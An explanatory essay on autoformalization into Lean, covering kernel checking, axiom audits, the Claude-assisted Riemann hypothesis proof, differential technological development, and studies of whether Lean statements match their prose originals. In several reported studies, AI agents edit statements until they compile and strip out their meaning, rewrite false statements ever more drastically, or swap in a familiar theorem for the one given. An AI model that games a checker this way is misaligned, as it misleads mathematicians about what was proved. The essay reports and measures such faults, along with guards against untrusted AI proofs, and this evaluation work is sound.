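# Autoformalization and the difference between formal and informal mathematical AI

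## Formal and informal mathematics as two ways for machines to reason

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for a computer program to check every step of a proof. It links two kinds of mathematical AI. Informal systems write proofs in prose, as mathematicians do in journal articles, and readers judge whether the argument holds. Formal systems write proofs in a formal language, most often Lean, and a program checks them. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software that checks a proof as a person or machine builds it.

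An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and it can be as rigorous as anyone likes. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) observe that even very rigorous prose omits a great deal of logical detail. They think a proof's distance from a formal version barely depends on how careful its prose looks.

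### One theorem, written twice

Take the claim that if n is an even natural number, then mn is even for every natural number m. A textbook proof is short. Since n is even, there is a natural number k with n = k + k. Then mn = m(k + k) = mk + mk, which is a number added to itself, so mn is even.

Here is the same proof in Lean, lightly adapted from the Spanish-language teaching site glc.us.es:

```lean
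import Mathlib

theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement that, for natural numbers m and n, if n is even (a hypothesis labelled `h`), then m * n is even. Everything after `by` is the proof. Its four lines are tactics, commands that each change what remains to prove. The first unpacks the hypothesis into a number k and the equation n = k + k, labelled `hk`. The second gives m * k as the number whose double should equal m * n. The third rewrites n as k + k, which leaves the goal m * (k + k) = m * k + m * k. The fourth, `ring`, proves this equation by routine algebra. The *Introduction* to an older edition of *Mathematics in Lean*, a Lean community textbook for newcomers, uses the same example to show the benefit of small steps with feedback after each one.

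The two versions above are about the same length, which is unusual. Specialists call the ratio of the formal version's length to the human version's length the de Bruijn factor. One guess, published on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), is that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of that field's theorems exist in Lean. In older projects, formalizing the four colour theorem took nearly five years and formalizing Kepler's conjecture took more than a decade, according to *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025).

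### What the kernel checks

According to *Terms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the elaborator translates what the user writes into a minimal core language. The result is then checked by the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. In the core language, every proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the theorem's statement. A bug in a tactic such as `ring` might produce a faulty object, but the kernel would then reject it, so users do not have to trust the tactic.

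Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean manual, the project aimed to combine the convenience of heavier automated tools with a kernel small enough for others to reimplement. Programmers have since done so in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Microsoft wanted Lean for checking that software works as intended, and mathematicians adopted it later. In 2021 Peter Scholze, one of the best-known among them, asked the community to check his complicated new proof in Lean, and it did. De Moura and his collaborator Sebastian Ullrich set up a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, in 2023 to develop the language, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

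With a kernel alone, every author would have to define even numbers from scratch. Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean proofs build, supplies definitions and theorems that others have already proved. In the example, it provides the meaning of `Even` and the `ring` tactic. It also covers a good deal of research mathematics. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalized the theory of the Riemann zeta function and its relatives for Mathlib, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. They also formally stated, but did not prove, the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which bears on how the primes are distributed.

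In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which makes it possible to state a lemma, postpone its proof and carry on with the main argument. Internally, Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's *Axioms*, "can be used to prove anything". An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Any user can add one, and Lean cannot check whether it is consistent with the rest. The manual shows the danger with a two-line example that declares a false statement as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

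It does keep track of them. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the proof depends, including those that enter through other theorems. Three of them are standard and harmless:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects become equal once one passes to the quotient by the relation.

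If `sorryAx` appears in the list, some part of the proof is missing. The audit is worth running because the editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even when a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`.

The Lean developers' guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI" (systems whose aims diverge from those of their users), the guide recommends a tool named comparator. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment, exports it, checks the export with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file. This process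 still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the person wrote the right statement.

Mathematicians ran checks of this kind on a very large proof in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no readable version, though Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his intention "to write it properly" later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules, replayed them through the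 kernel and found that the five main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Two further tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. The kernel could not confirm this because it only checks that a proof establishes the statement it comes with. Passing the kernel's check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said no human yet fully understands the proof.

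### Two lines of research

Language models first learn mathematics in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a huge body of text that includes textbooks and papers. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, the attempts are scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Prose systems and Lean systems differ mainly in where the score comes from.

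Prose systems are easy to score on problems with numerical answers, because a program can compare each answer with a key. Proofs have no such key. People can grade them, but their time is expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences and replace the graders. Asperti and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement for human feedback. Its weakness is that the reward model's grade is an estimate. Language models write fluent and persuasive text whether or not it is correct, and both people and models can miss a subtle error in a well-written proof.

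A Lean prover is scored by the proof assistant, which checks whether each tactic is valid and whether the proof is complete. No separate grader is needed, and style doesn't affect the score. However, the prover must supply every step that prose would skip, and it may get no sign of whether a long attempt will work until the proof succeeds or fails. There is also much less formal mathematics to train on. Weng and colleagues treat this scarcity as a central obstacle. LeanDojo, one of the larger collections taken directly from Mathlib, has 122,517 entries, a tiny amount compared with the prose used to train language models. In January 2026 Asperti and colleagues still judged writing formal proofs to be far more brittle than writing ordinary computer code, although both use artificial languages with strict rules.

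Each approach had an early success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in 2024, working in Lean with a companion program for geometry, and the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with proofs written in prose. Systems have since far surpassed both results, as the Riemann proof shows.

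### What autoformalization means

In the mid-2010s, Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban were trying to parse informal mathematics into formal mathematics by machine, and the word "autoformalization" dates from a 2018 paper they wrote with Qingxiang Wang. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 papers on autoformalization and closely related tasks. They found that only one group of researchers had attempted a formal definition of autoformalization in the 32 papers on mathematics in proof assistants, so they proposed their own.

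Mensfelt and colleagues' definition has four ingredients: an informal language, a part of that language that deals with a particular subject, a formal language, and a criterion E for when two expressions mean the same thing. To formalize is to turn an expression from the chosen part of the informal language into a valid expression of the formal one that is equivalent according to E. Autoformalization is formalization done by a computer. E is the difficult ingredient because ordinary language is ambiguous and no program can look up what a sentence means. They therefore add a validation criterion V, a test that approximates E and that a computer can run.

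For mathematics, the task has two parts. Statement translation puts a theorem's claim and the definitions it needs into Lean, without the proof. In the example above, it would produce the line that begins with `theorem`. Proof translation turns the written argument into a Lean proof of that statement, here the four tactic lines. Usage of the term varies a little. Weng and colleagues define autoformalization as a transformation of propositions, though their survey also covers proofs.

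Lean's kernel rejects a broken proof, but it may not detect a mistranslated statement. Suppose a translator wrote `Even (n * n)` where the source had m times n. The new statement has a correct proof, and Lean would accept it, even though it proves a different and weaker theorem.

Asperti and colleagues give several reasons why translating prose into formal mathematics is difficult. A translator has to reconstruct steps the author left implicit, work out what ambiguous references point to, and choose among several plausible formal versions of one argument. Even the toy example involves a choice, because the older edition of the Lean textbook writes an even number as 2 * k, while the Lean proof above uses k + k. A translator who mixes up the two will write steps that do not fit. Translating Lean into prose is easier, so researchers have had GPT-4 translate Mathlib and a large archive of proofs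 in Isabelle, another proof assistant, into English to produce matched pairs for training.

### Differential technological development

Some people value formal provers for safety reasons, drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that bans on profitable technologies would usually be evaded, and that people have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore urged them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, even if it does good in other ways. Nielsen (2024),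 in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, warns that technologies are often harder to sort than they seem, since even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side, and notes that funders increasingly use the idea to make decisions. Formal theorem proving arguably counts as protective because a small checker can certify the work of an untrusted system, including a proof that a piece of software meets its specification (a formal statement of what the software is supposed to do). That argument is weaker if reliable autoformalization would let any system that proves things in prose prove them in Lean too, because money spent on either kind of prover would then advance both.

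## The argument that autoformalization merges the two tracks

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Models can translate informal statements and proofs into Lean reliably, at a cost that is small beside the cost of finding the proof.
2. A system that can prove something informally can therefore prove it formally.
3. Money spent on either kind of prover therefore advances both.
4. Any differential advantage of formal provers (the degree to which advancing them helps safety more than it helps dangerous capability) therefore lasts only while translation is hard.

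We can call step 2 inheritance and step 3 spillover. No author seems to have presented all four steps together. The argument combines remarks by people who were mostly discussing something else, and each inference needs some additional support.

### What "reliable" and "cheap" would have to mean

When the kernel rejects a garbled proof, the model can try again, so unreliable proof translation only raises the cost of computing. But the kernel can accept mistranslated statements and definitions, and small error rates add up. Suppose a project needs 100 new definitions, and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and further attempts don't help unless somebody can tell which definitions are wrong. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that no sound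 automatic method exists for comparing a Lean statement with its prose original.

Let c be the effort of finding an informal proof and t the effort of translating it. The Lean proof then takes c + t, which is 1 + t/c times as much effort as the informal one, and step 1 amounts to the claim that t/c is small. That ratio depends heavily on what the library already contains. The Lean community's check of Scholze's proof took a year and a half, because volunteers had to formalize much of the underlying theory before they could even state the theorem. Math Inc. took three weeks to formalize, with AI assistance, a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. People working by hand had earlier spent a year and a half on the ordinary version. But Mathlib already contained the complex analysis Math Inc. needed, and human experts had written a blueprint,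 a plan that splits the proof into very small lemmas. Min and colleagues, who report both figures, think such blueprints are closer to formal language than to textbook prose, so the three weeks leave out some of the translation work.

Part of t is fixed for each field. If formalizing a field's definitions and basic lemmas takes F, and each theorem after that takes v, then n theorems take an average of F/n + v each. The first theorem in a new field may therefore take a prohibitive amount of work to translate, and the hundredth very little. In April 2026 Min and colleagues wrote that no method even attempted to build a field's foundations by machine. In their worked example, Euclidean geometry, the best translator scored 71.4 percent on theorem statements, after people had formalized everything those statements depended on. Their judgement is probably out of date, because Alpöge's Riemann proof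 appeared seven months later, and its 17 million lines can hardly rest on Mathlib's existing theory alone.

### From translation to inheritance

To inherit an informal result, a system only has to produce some Lean proof of the right statement. Min and colleagues distinguish this from faithful translation, which has to preserve a particular argument. A model might read an informal proof, keep the main idea and work out the details in Lean in its own way. A guided proof is any Lean proof of an already fixed statement that a system finds by using an informal proof as a guide. Such a proof is enough to inherit the result, even if the model would be poor at faithful translation.

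In another respect, inheritance requires more than good translation, because the informal proof must be correct. If a system's informal proof of a theorem is correct with probability p, and a correct proof is successfully translated into Lean with probability q, then this method yields a Lean proof with probability pq. Graders may pass some informal proofs that have gaps, in which case the system's formal record will look worse than its informal record even if q is 1.

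Inheritance could also hold without translation, because general models may be good at both formal and informal mathematics. A model that writes Lean well because it writes all code well doesn't need to translate anything. Min and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Emberson and Edelman, which found that models' scores on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tests correlate strongly. That suggests a shared ability, although the scores would also correlate if developers were just making each new model larger and training it on more of everything.

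### From ability to money

Steps 1 and 2 run from prose to Lean, while step 3 runs both ways. Given inheritance, it is fair to conclude that funding prose systems also advances formal proving, but nothing so far supports the claim that funding Lean provers advances informal reasoning.

One could try to fill the gap by translating Lean proofs back into prose, which is the easier direction, so that whatever a formal prover found would also have an informal version. But this would add to informal mathematics only where Lean provers were ahead of prose systems, and readers might not get much from a prose version of 17 million lines. A more ambitious hope, which Christian Szegedy set out in a 2020 paper on autoformalization as a path to general reasoning AI, is that formal work makes models reason better in general. That is a separate empirical claim, and easy translation between Lean and prose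 doesn't establish it.

Complete inheritance also creates a problem for step 3. If a prose system with a translator can already produce every Lean proof that anybody wants, a donor who pays for a dedicated Lean prover may add nothing. Cheap translation makes such redundant funding at least as likely as funding that advances both fields.

Step 4 does not follow from spillover alone, either. Suppose a million dollars for a Lean prover raises formal ability by ten units and informal ability by one, while the same sum for a prose system raises each by ten. Both grants advance both fields, yet a funder who worried about informal ability would still have a strong reason to prefer the Lean prover. The advantage disappears only if the two grants have roughly the same effects. Step 4 also assumes that the advantage exists and that it comes from formal provers being separate. If it comes instead from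 having proofs that a program can check, easy translation would supply more such proofs.

### Who has held parts of it

Alex Ray, who worked on AI alignment, made the clearest early statement of step 4 in a brief note on the forum LessWrong, in a thread of his that opens with *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*. He probably wrote it around the beginning of 2022, since it appears among his comments on a December 2021 report about eliciting latent knowledge and uses the acronym PASTA, which the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky coined in 2021 for AI that automates science and technology.

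Ray thought a purely mathematical prover would be more likely to do good than a PASTA system and less likely to cause a catastrophe, but also less useful. He hoped it would improve the verification of software and cryptography, and so help give defenders the upper hand in information security. But he also thought strong privacy might make it harder to monitor the development of dangerous AI, and research on provers might lead to a breakthrough in general AI. He considered such a breakthrough unlikely, because the theorem-proving systems of the time were much more like the game-playing program AlphaGo than a machine that had read and understood all of mathematics. If the field moved towards such a machine, he would be less "differentially-optimistic" and would rate theorem proving much like AI research in general.

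A commenter replied that better verification would not be enough for defenders unless somebody worked out what the specifications should say, and that better theorem proving would help little with the hard parts of that work. Ray agreed, and added that he didn't really know of any other way for good theorem proving to reduce risk from AI, so his case rests on security.

Ray's note does not mention translation into Lean. He worried that research on provers might contribute to general AI, which is the half of step 3 that steps 1 and 2 do not support. But a reliable autoformalizer would have to read mathematical papers well, so building one would move the field in the direction he described. The field has moved that way anyway. Alpöge found his Riemann proof with Claude, a general-purpose model, and by Ray's own test, little of his special optimism should apply to provers of that kind.

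Another forum user doubted the advantage itself. Soon after Carnegie Mellon University set up the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics in 2021, this user asked, *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* The user hoped that automated proving might make it easier to reason about problems of AI motivation, but saw no way to bound what superhuman mathematical reasoning could do or to keep it from involving the pursuit of real-world goals. On this view, a model that learned to predict which conclusions follow from which assumptions would have acquired the mind of a mathematician. If so, Ray's advantage never existed, even when translation was hard. But this is more an intuition than an argument, and a system can be superhuman at one exacting kind of reasoning and useless at everything else, as AlphaGo was.

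Albert Jiang took a doctorate in AI for formal mathematics, then moved to informal reasoning at the French company Mistral AI. Some time after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, he wrote an essay to justify the change. One of his doctoral examiners had asked whether it was futile to teach machines formal mathematics when mature mathematicians work largely by intuition, which they can turn into rigorous argument whenever they need to. Jiang answered that machines would have to pass through formal rigour first. He later saw a large flaw in this answer, which assumed that machines and people reach mathematical ability by the same path.

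He moved for practical reasons. He thought that doing well in mathematics takes a frontier model, and that the companies building them won't turn to formal methods until that looks like the easiest way forward. Informal training also still had plenty to gain from scale. So anyone working on formal mathematics without a frontier model had to keep asking whether the next general model would make the work obsolete, as the language models BERT and GPT-3 had done to many older language-processing tasks. This conclusion is close to inheritance, but it doesn't involve translation, since the general model overtakes the specialist. It also fits redundancy better than spillover, because the money spent on the specialist would not have advanced either field for long.

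Yet Jiang expected formal tools to matter eventually. Training needs plentiful, accurate and varied signals, and he thought accuracy and variety were hard for AI to come by. He was also sceptical of the popular idea that models can easily improve themselves because checking a proof is easier than finding one, since models have seen so few examples of checking that it may be just as hard for them. He suggested that developers might at some point have to build a formal system with "two-way bridges" to natural language. He called the pain "large but constant", and preferable to computing costs that grow explosively. He also said he would be happy to be wrong if informal mathematics turned out to be enough.

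In the 2025 post *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning*, the pseudonymous blogger gasstationmanager described moving back and forth between informal and formal reasoning within a single piece of work. The blogger counts reasoning as formal if the reasoner can get feedback from a program such as Lean, and as informal otherwise. By this definition, any prose model becomes a formal reasoner once somebody connects it to Lean, and autoformalization is one formal task among several. A typical attempt starts with an informal proof, turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, and hands the easy gaps to automated tools. If a gap is hard to fill, the model goes back to prose for a new idea and then returns to Lean. Error messages and counterexamples can also show that the informal plan was bad. The two ways of working are therefore hard to separate in practice. But a model that does better with Lean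 attached may reason no better without it, and only improvement without Lean would count as spillover into informal ability.

Min and colleagues reject the view that researchers should favour informal reasoning over formal work. They grant that prose systems have far more training data, need no special syntax and did well at the 2025 Olympiad. But they reply that a program can check a formal proof, so collaborators can trust one another's contributions without inspecting every detail. They also argue that formal provers can improve through search as well as by learning from data, whereas informal reasoning can improve only from data and may plateau. The point about trust is sound, and it would hold even if inheritance were complete, since people would then want prose systems to deliver their results in Lean. The point about search is weaker, because prose systems also use extra computing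 to try many approaches, although they lack a dependable test of which attempt succeeded.

### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, no difference remains between the two fields. The ratio t/c falls to nearly zero in every branch of mathematics, and a model can prove in Lean whatever it can prove in prose. In the weak version, a gap remains, but it is modest and predictable. For example, a Lean proof might take twice as much computing as an informal one, and anybody could plan for that.

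Being able to predict how long formalization will take matters here as much as how long it takes. If most theorems could be formalized in Lean overnight but one in twenty unexpectedly took a year, nobody could promise a Lean proof by a given date.

Jiang's picture is closer to the weak version, except that his bridges take a lot of work to build, and that work is done only once. If the bridge for one field also serves the next, the work per theorem becomes small once there are enough theorems. The missing foundations that Min and colleagues describe are a reason to doubt this, because every new field may require its own initial work.

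If the strong version is true, a funder choosing between a prose system and a Lean prover is choosing between two routes to the same Lean proofs. If the weak version is true, a funder can still make a distinctive contribution by paying for libraries, translators and ways of checking statements. These would lower the remaining cost of formalization, and a company that trains general models on prose may not supply them by itself. The weak version is also harder to refute. A single theorem that a model can prove in prose but cannot get into Lean with reasonable effort would refute the strong version, whereas the weak version fails only if such theorems are common or if nobody can predict which ones they will be.

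## Whether the Lean statement says what was meant

Step 1 covers both statements and proofs. Statements are harder to verify because the kernel cannot check them against the claim the mathematician had in mind.

Giving the kernel the original claim as well cannot fix this. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain why in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, adapting an argument that James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988. A program can compare two texts for meaning only if both are formal. So somebody has to write the informal question Q formally, as S′, before the program can compare it with the Lean statement S. But then somebody has to ask whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the original problem. The regress ends only when a reader judges that some formal text means the same as the informal one.

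Kallel and El Louadi conclude that machines cannot do this job even in principle, but the regress only rules out a proof that a translation is faithful. A language model might still read S and Q and judge them as well as a specialist would. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can do this.

### How n^(3/2) became n

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a small example from a Lean project about the prime number theorem that he was working on with others. One part of the project needed an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, translated into Lean. Tao didn't review the translation carefully enough because it passed Lean's type check and looked right. AlphaProof proved the statement very quickly, but a contributor then pointed out that it was wrong.

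The problem was that Lean drops the remainder when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 is 1 and the term n^(3/2) had become n^1. For n = 100, the term equals 100 in Lean instead of the intended 1,000. AlphaProof had found a valid proof, but of a different inequality from the one intended.

Tao considered this a minor delay. If the final theorems were stated correctly, someone would eventually have tried to use the lemma in the larger argument and found that it didn't fit. People therefore have to check the final theorem and every definition its statement relies on, but they can skip the lemmas in between. Tao also said that a human formalizer might have noticed that the lemma was oddly worded or suspiciously easy, while an automated tool may not.

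Division of natural numbers is one of several such traps. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies conventional values where a textbook would leave the expression undefined. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and the real square root of −1 is 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for these and similar traps on five collections used to score Lean provers, which held about 10,000 problems including variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. Because the variants overlap and many warnings are harmless, these numbers are not error rates, but they show that faulty statements can remain in collections that many research groups use.

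A formal statement can also be trivially true because one of its definitions is too narrow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an example from kinetic theory, the study of gases as moving particles. The theorem referred to a class of test functions, but as formalized, that class contained only the zero function, so the theorem held trivially. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the mistake.

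### How often translators get statements wrong

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They produced complete Lean versions of 84 of the book's 175 statements, and for 12 more they wrote the statement but left gaps in the proof. Meek and colleagues then audited this work, which they call OpenMath, along with two earlier formalizations of whole textbooks, M2F and RepoProver.

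For each item, a judge model compared the textbook's wording with the Lean statement, without seeing the proof, and assessed whether each implied the other. If both implications held, the translation counted as faithful. If the Lean statement implied the textbook's but not the reverse, it was stronger than the original, which is acceptable. If the Lean statement did not imply the textbook's, it counted as divergent. The judge classified 40 of 95 OpenMath statements as divergent (42 percent), 463 of 1,864 in M2F (25 percent) and 253 of 1,438 in RepoProver (18 percent).

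Meek and colleagues found three recurring faults, none of which stops the code from compiling:

- Some translations were incomplete. One textbook definition introduces three quantities together, and the Lean version defines only one of them.
- Others added hypotheses. One theorem acquired a bound on the size of a matrix that the textbook doesn't assume, which makes the Lean theorem weaker.
- Others restricted a parameter. A theorem about n × n matrices for every n became seven theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7, and no finite list of cases adds up to the general claim.

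Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the OpenMath verdicts and agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten divergences. If the judge was wrong that often throughout, OpenMath's true divergence rate would be nearer 34 percent than 42, though ten divergences is a small sample. The M2F figure is much weaker evidence. For all but 30 of its items, the judge compared the Lean statement with M2F's own description of the theorem, so the figure mostly measures how often two of M2F's own outputs differed. *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert compared the statements with the sources and found nothing to change, but the developers kept no item-by-item record of that audit, so M2F's real error rate remains unknown.

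Errors in a formalized textbook also matter more than the error in Tao's lemma did. A reader may want any theorem in the book for its own sake, and many of the theorems are not used in any later proof that would expose a mistake.

Newer models seem to do far better, at least on familiar material. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested models on 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the two newest translators, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Judges make some rejections by mistake, so the last column of the table counts only those that further review attributed to the translator.

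| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections due to translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The agent in the second row could see Lean's error messages and repair its work. Across the versions of the agent that Zhang and colleagues tried, access to these messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles may remove its mathematical content. In one case, a condition about loops in the plane became one that every function satisfies.

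For Astra and Opus 5.5, the review found only four errors among the 54 rejected translations. Two models, Opus 5.5 itself and GPT-6.1 Sol, did this review, whereas humans had checked the agent's rejections. On cases that people had already labelled, the same two models missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the error rate found, about 1 percent of the translations that compiled, is a minimum. Both translators may also have seen the textbooks in training. Most importantly for step 1, the translators were told not to invent definitions, so the test covers only statements that Mathlib's vocabulary can already express. The OpenMath agents had to work largely outside that vocabulary.

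A model may also translate a familiar theorem instead of the one it was given. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, gave seven models 744 theorems with informal proofs from two standard collections and asked for complete Lean versions. They first paraphrased the problems without changing the mathematics. Depending on the wording, between 17.2 and 22.5 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs on the competition problems were fully correct. One paraphrase raised a smaller prover's share from 1.2 to 12.7 percent.

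They then made 2,637 small edits, such as changing a number or reversing an inequality, and checked whether the Lean text contained the edit or the original. Among outputs that clearly used one version or the other, ProofBridge, a model trained for this kind of translation, kept edits to the statements of competition problems about 80 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept them about 23 percent of the time and otherwise restored the original. Every model kept edits inside proofs less often. The test is harsh because an edit may make the theorem false, which pushes a model that must supply a compiling proof to change it back. Still, a mathematician who wants to formalize a variant of a famous theorem could get the famous theorem instead.

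### Three ways to measure faithfulness

An equivalence proof is the most rigorous test. If a trusted Lean version R of the claim already exists, a program can search for Lean proofs that R implies the new statement S and that S implies R. But any two theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without the other, so the test must require each proof to use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues applied a test of this kind, called BEq, to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. It certified 113 pairs as equivalent. For the other 70, the search reached its limit before finding a proof, which doesn't show that the statements differ. BEq certified just under half of the pairs whose two translations were written differently. The method is also usually unavailable for a new theorem, which rarely has a trusted Lean version to serve as R.

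Judge models need no reference, but they also make mistakes. GPT-5.2 graded two essentially identical translations 10 and 2. The judge in Meek and colleagues' audit rejected a definition because it took a constant as an input where the textbook says that some constant exists, although taking the constant as an input is a common idiom in Mathlib. Judges can also be too lenient. *AI4SLT* (2026), about a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI agent working on them. The agent could not finish the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

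Some researchers have a second model translate the Lean statement back into prose, without seeing the original prose, and compare the two versions. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, points out that the second model may misdescribe the code. He is building a rule-based translator instead, which removes that source of error but leaves the comparison to a human reader.

Judges also become less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of a translator's output is unfaithful, then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 percent, of the translations the judge rejects are in fact unfaithful. If only 1 percent of the output is unfaithful, that share falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues derive this relation and think it explains why nearly all the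 rejections of translations by Astra and Opus 5.5 were false alarms.

Researchers test the other measures against the judgment of human experts, who also disagree. One textbook statement holds that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but lacks the identity. The Lean statement is therefore false, yet three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On the rejected translations they reviewed, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 percent of the time, while the two-model review agreed with the human majority on 80 percent. This suggests that models read university-level statements about as well as people do, which is evidence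 against Kallel and El Louadi's claim that only people can do the reading.

A fourth check is to try to prove or refute the statement. In *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors, volunteers prove simple test lemmas about each new definition, and provers regularly try to prove or refute the statements. When a prover settles a supposedly hard problem, the cause is usually a mistranslation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations so far. This method catches statements that are false or too easy, but it misses those that are wrong and still hard. It also depends on someone being suspicious of an easy success, and in Tao's case nobody was at first.

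### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Checking a statement may be error-prone, but it is far less work than checking a proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its proof runs to hundreds of pages that few people could check. With a Lean proof, a person need only confirm that a short formal statement expresses the theorem. Miranda grants that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but argues that people can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and let the kernel check the rest.

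Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a reader has to check. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof, and put the statements in separate files. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, or 0.263 percent of the total. But the statement files contained 218 definitions that OpenAI's model had written instead of taking them from Mathlib, and a reader has to compare each of these with its standard meaning.

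The Riemann hypothesis is close to the ideal case for Miranda. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Mathlib's statement of it is older than Alpöge's proof, and Loeffler and Stoll had used the same definitions to prove known theorems, which would have been difficult if the definitions were wrong. So once the two statements had been matched, people could know what Alpöge had proved without reading his proof.

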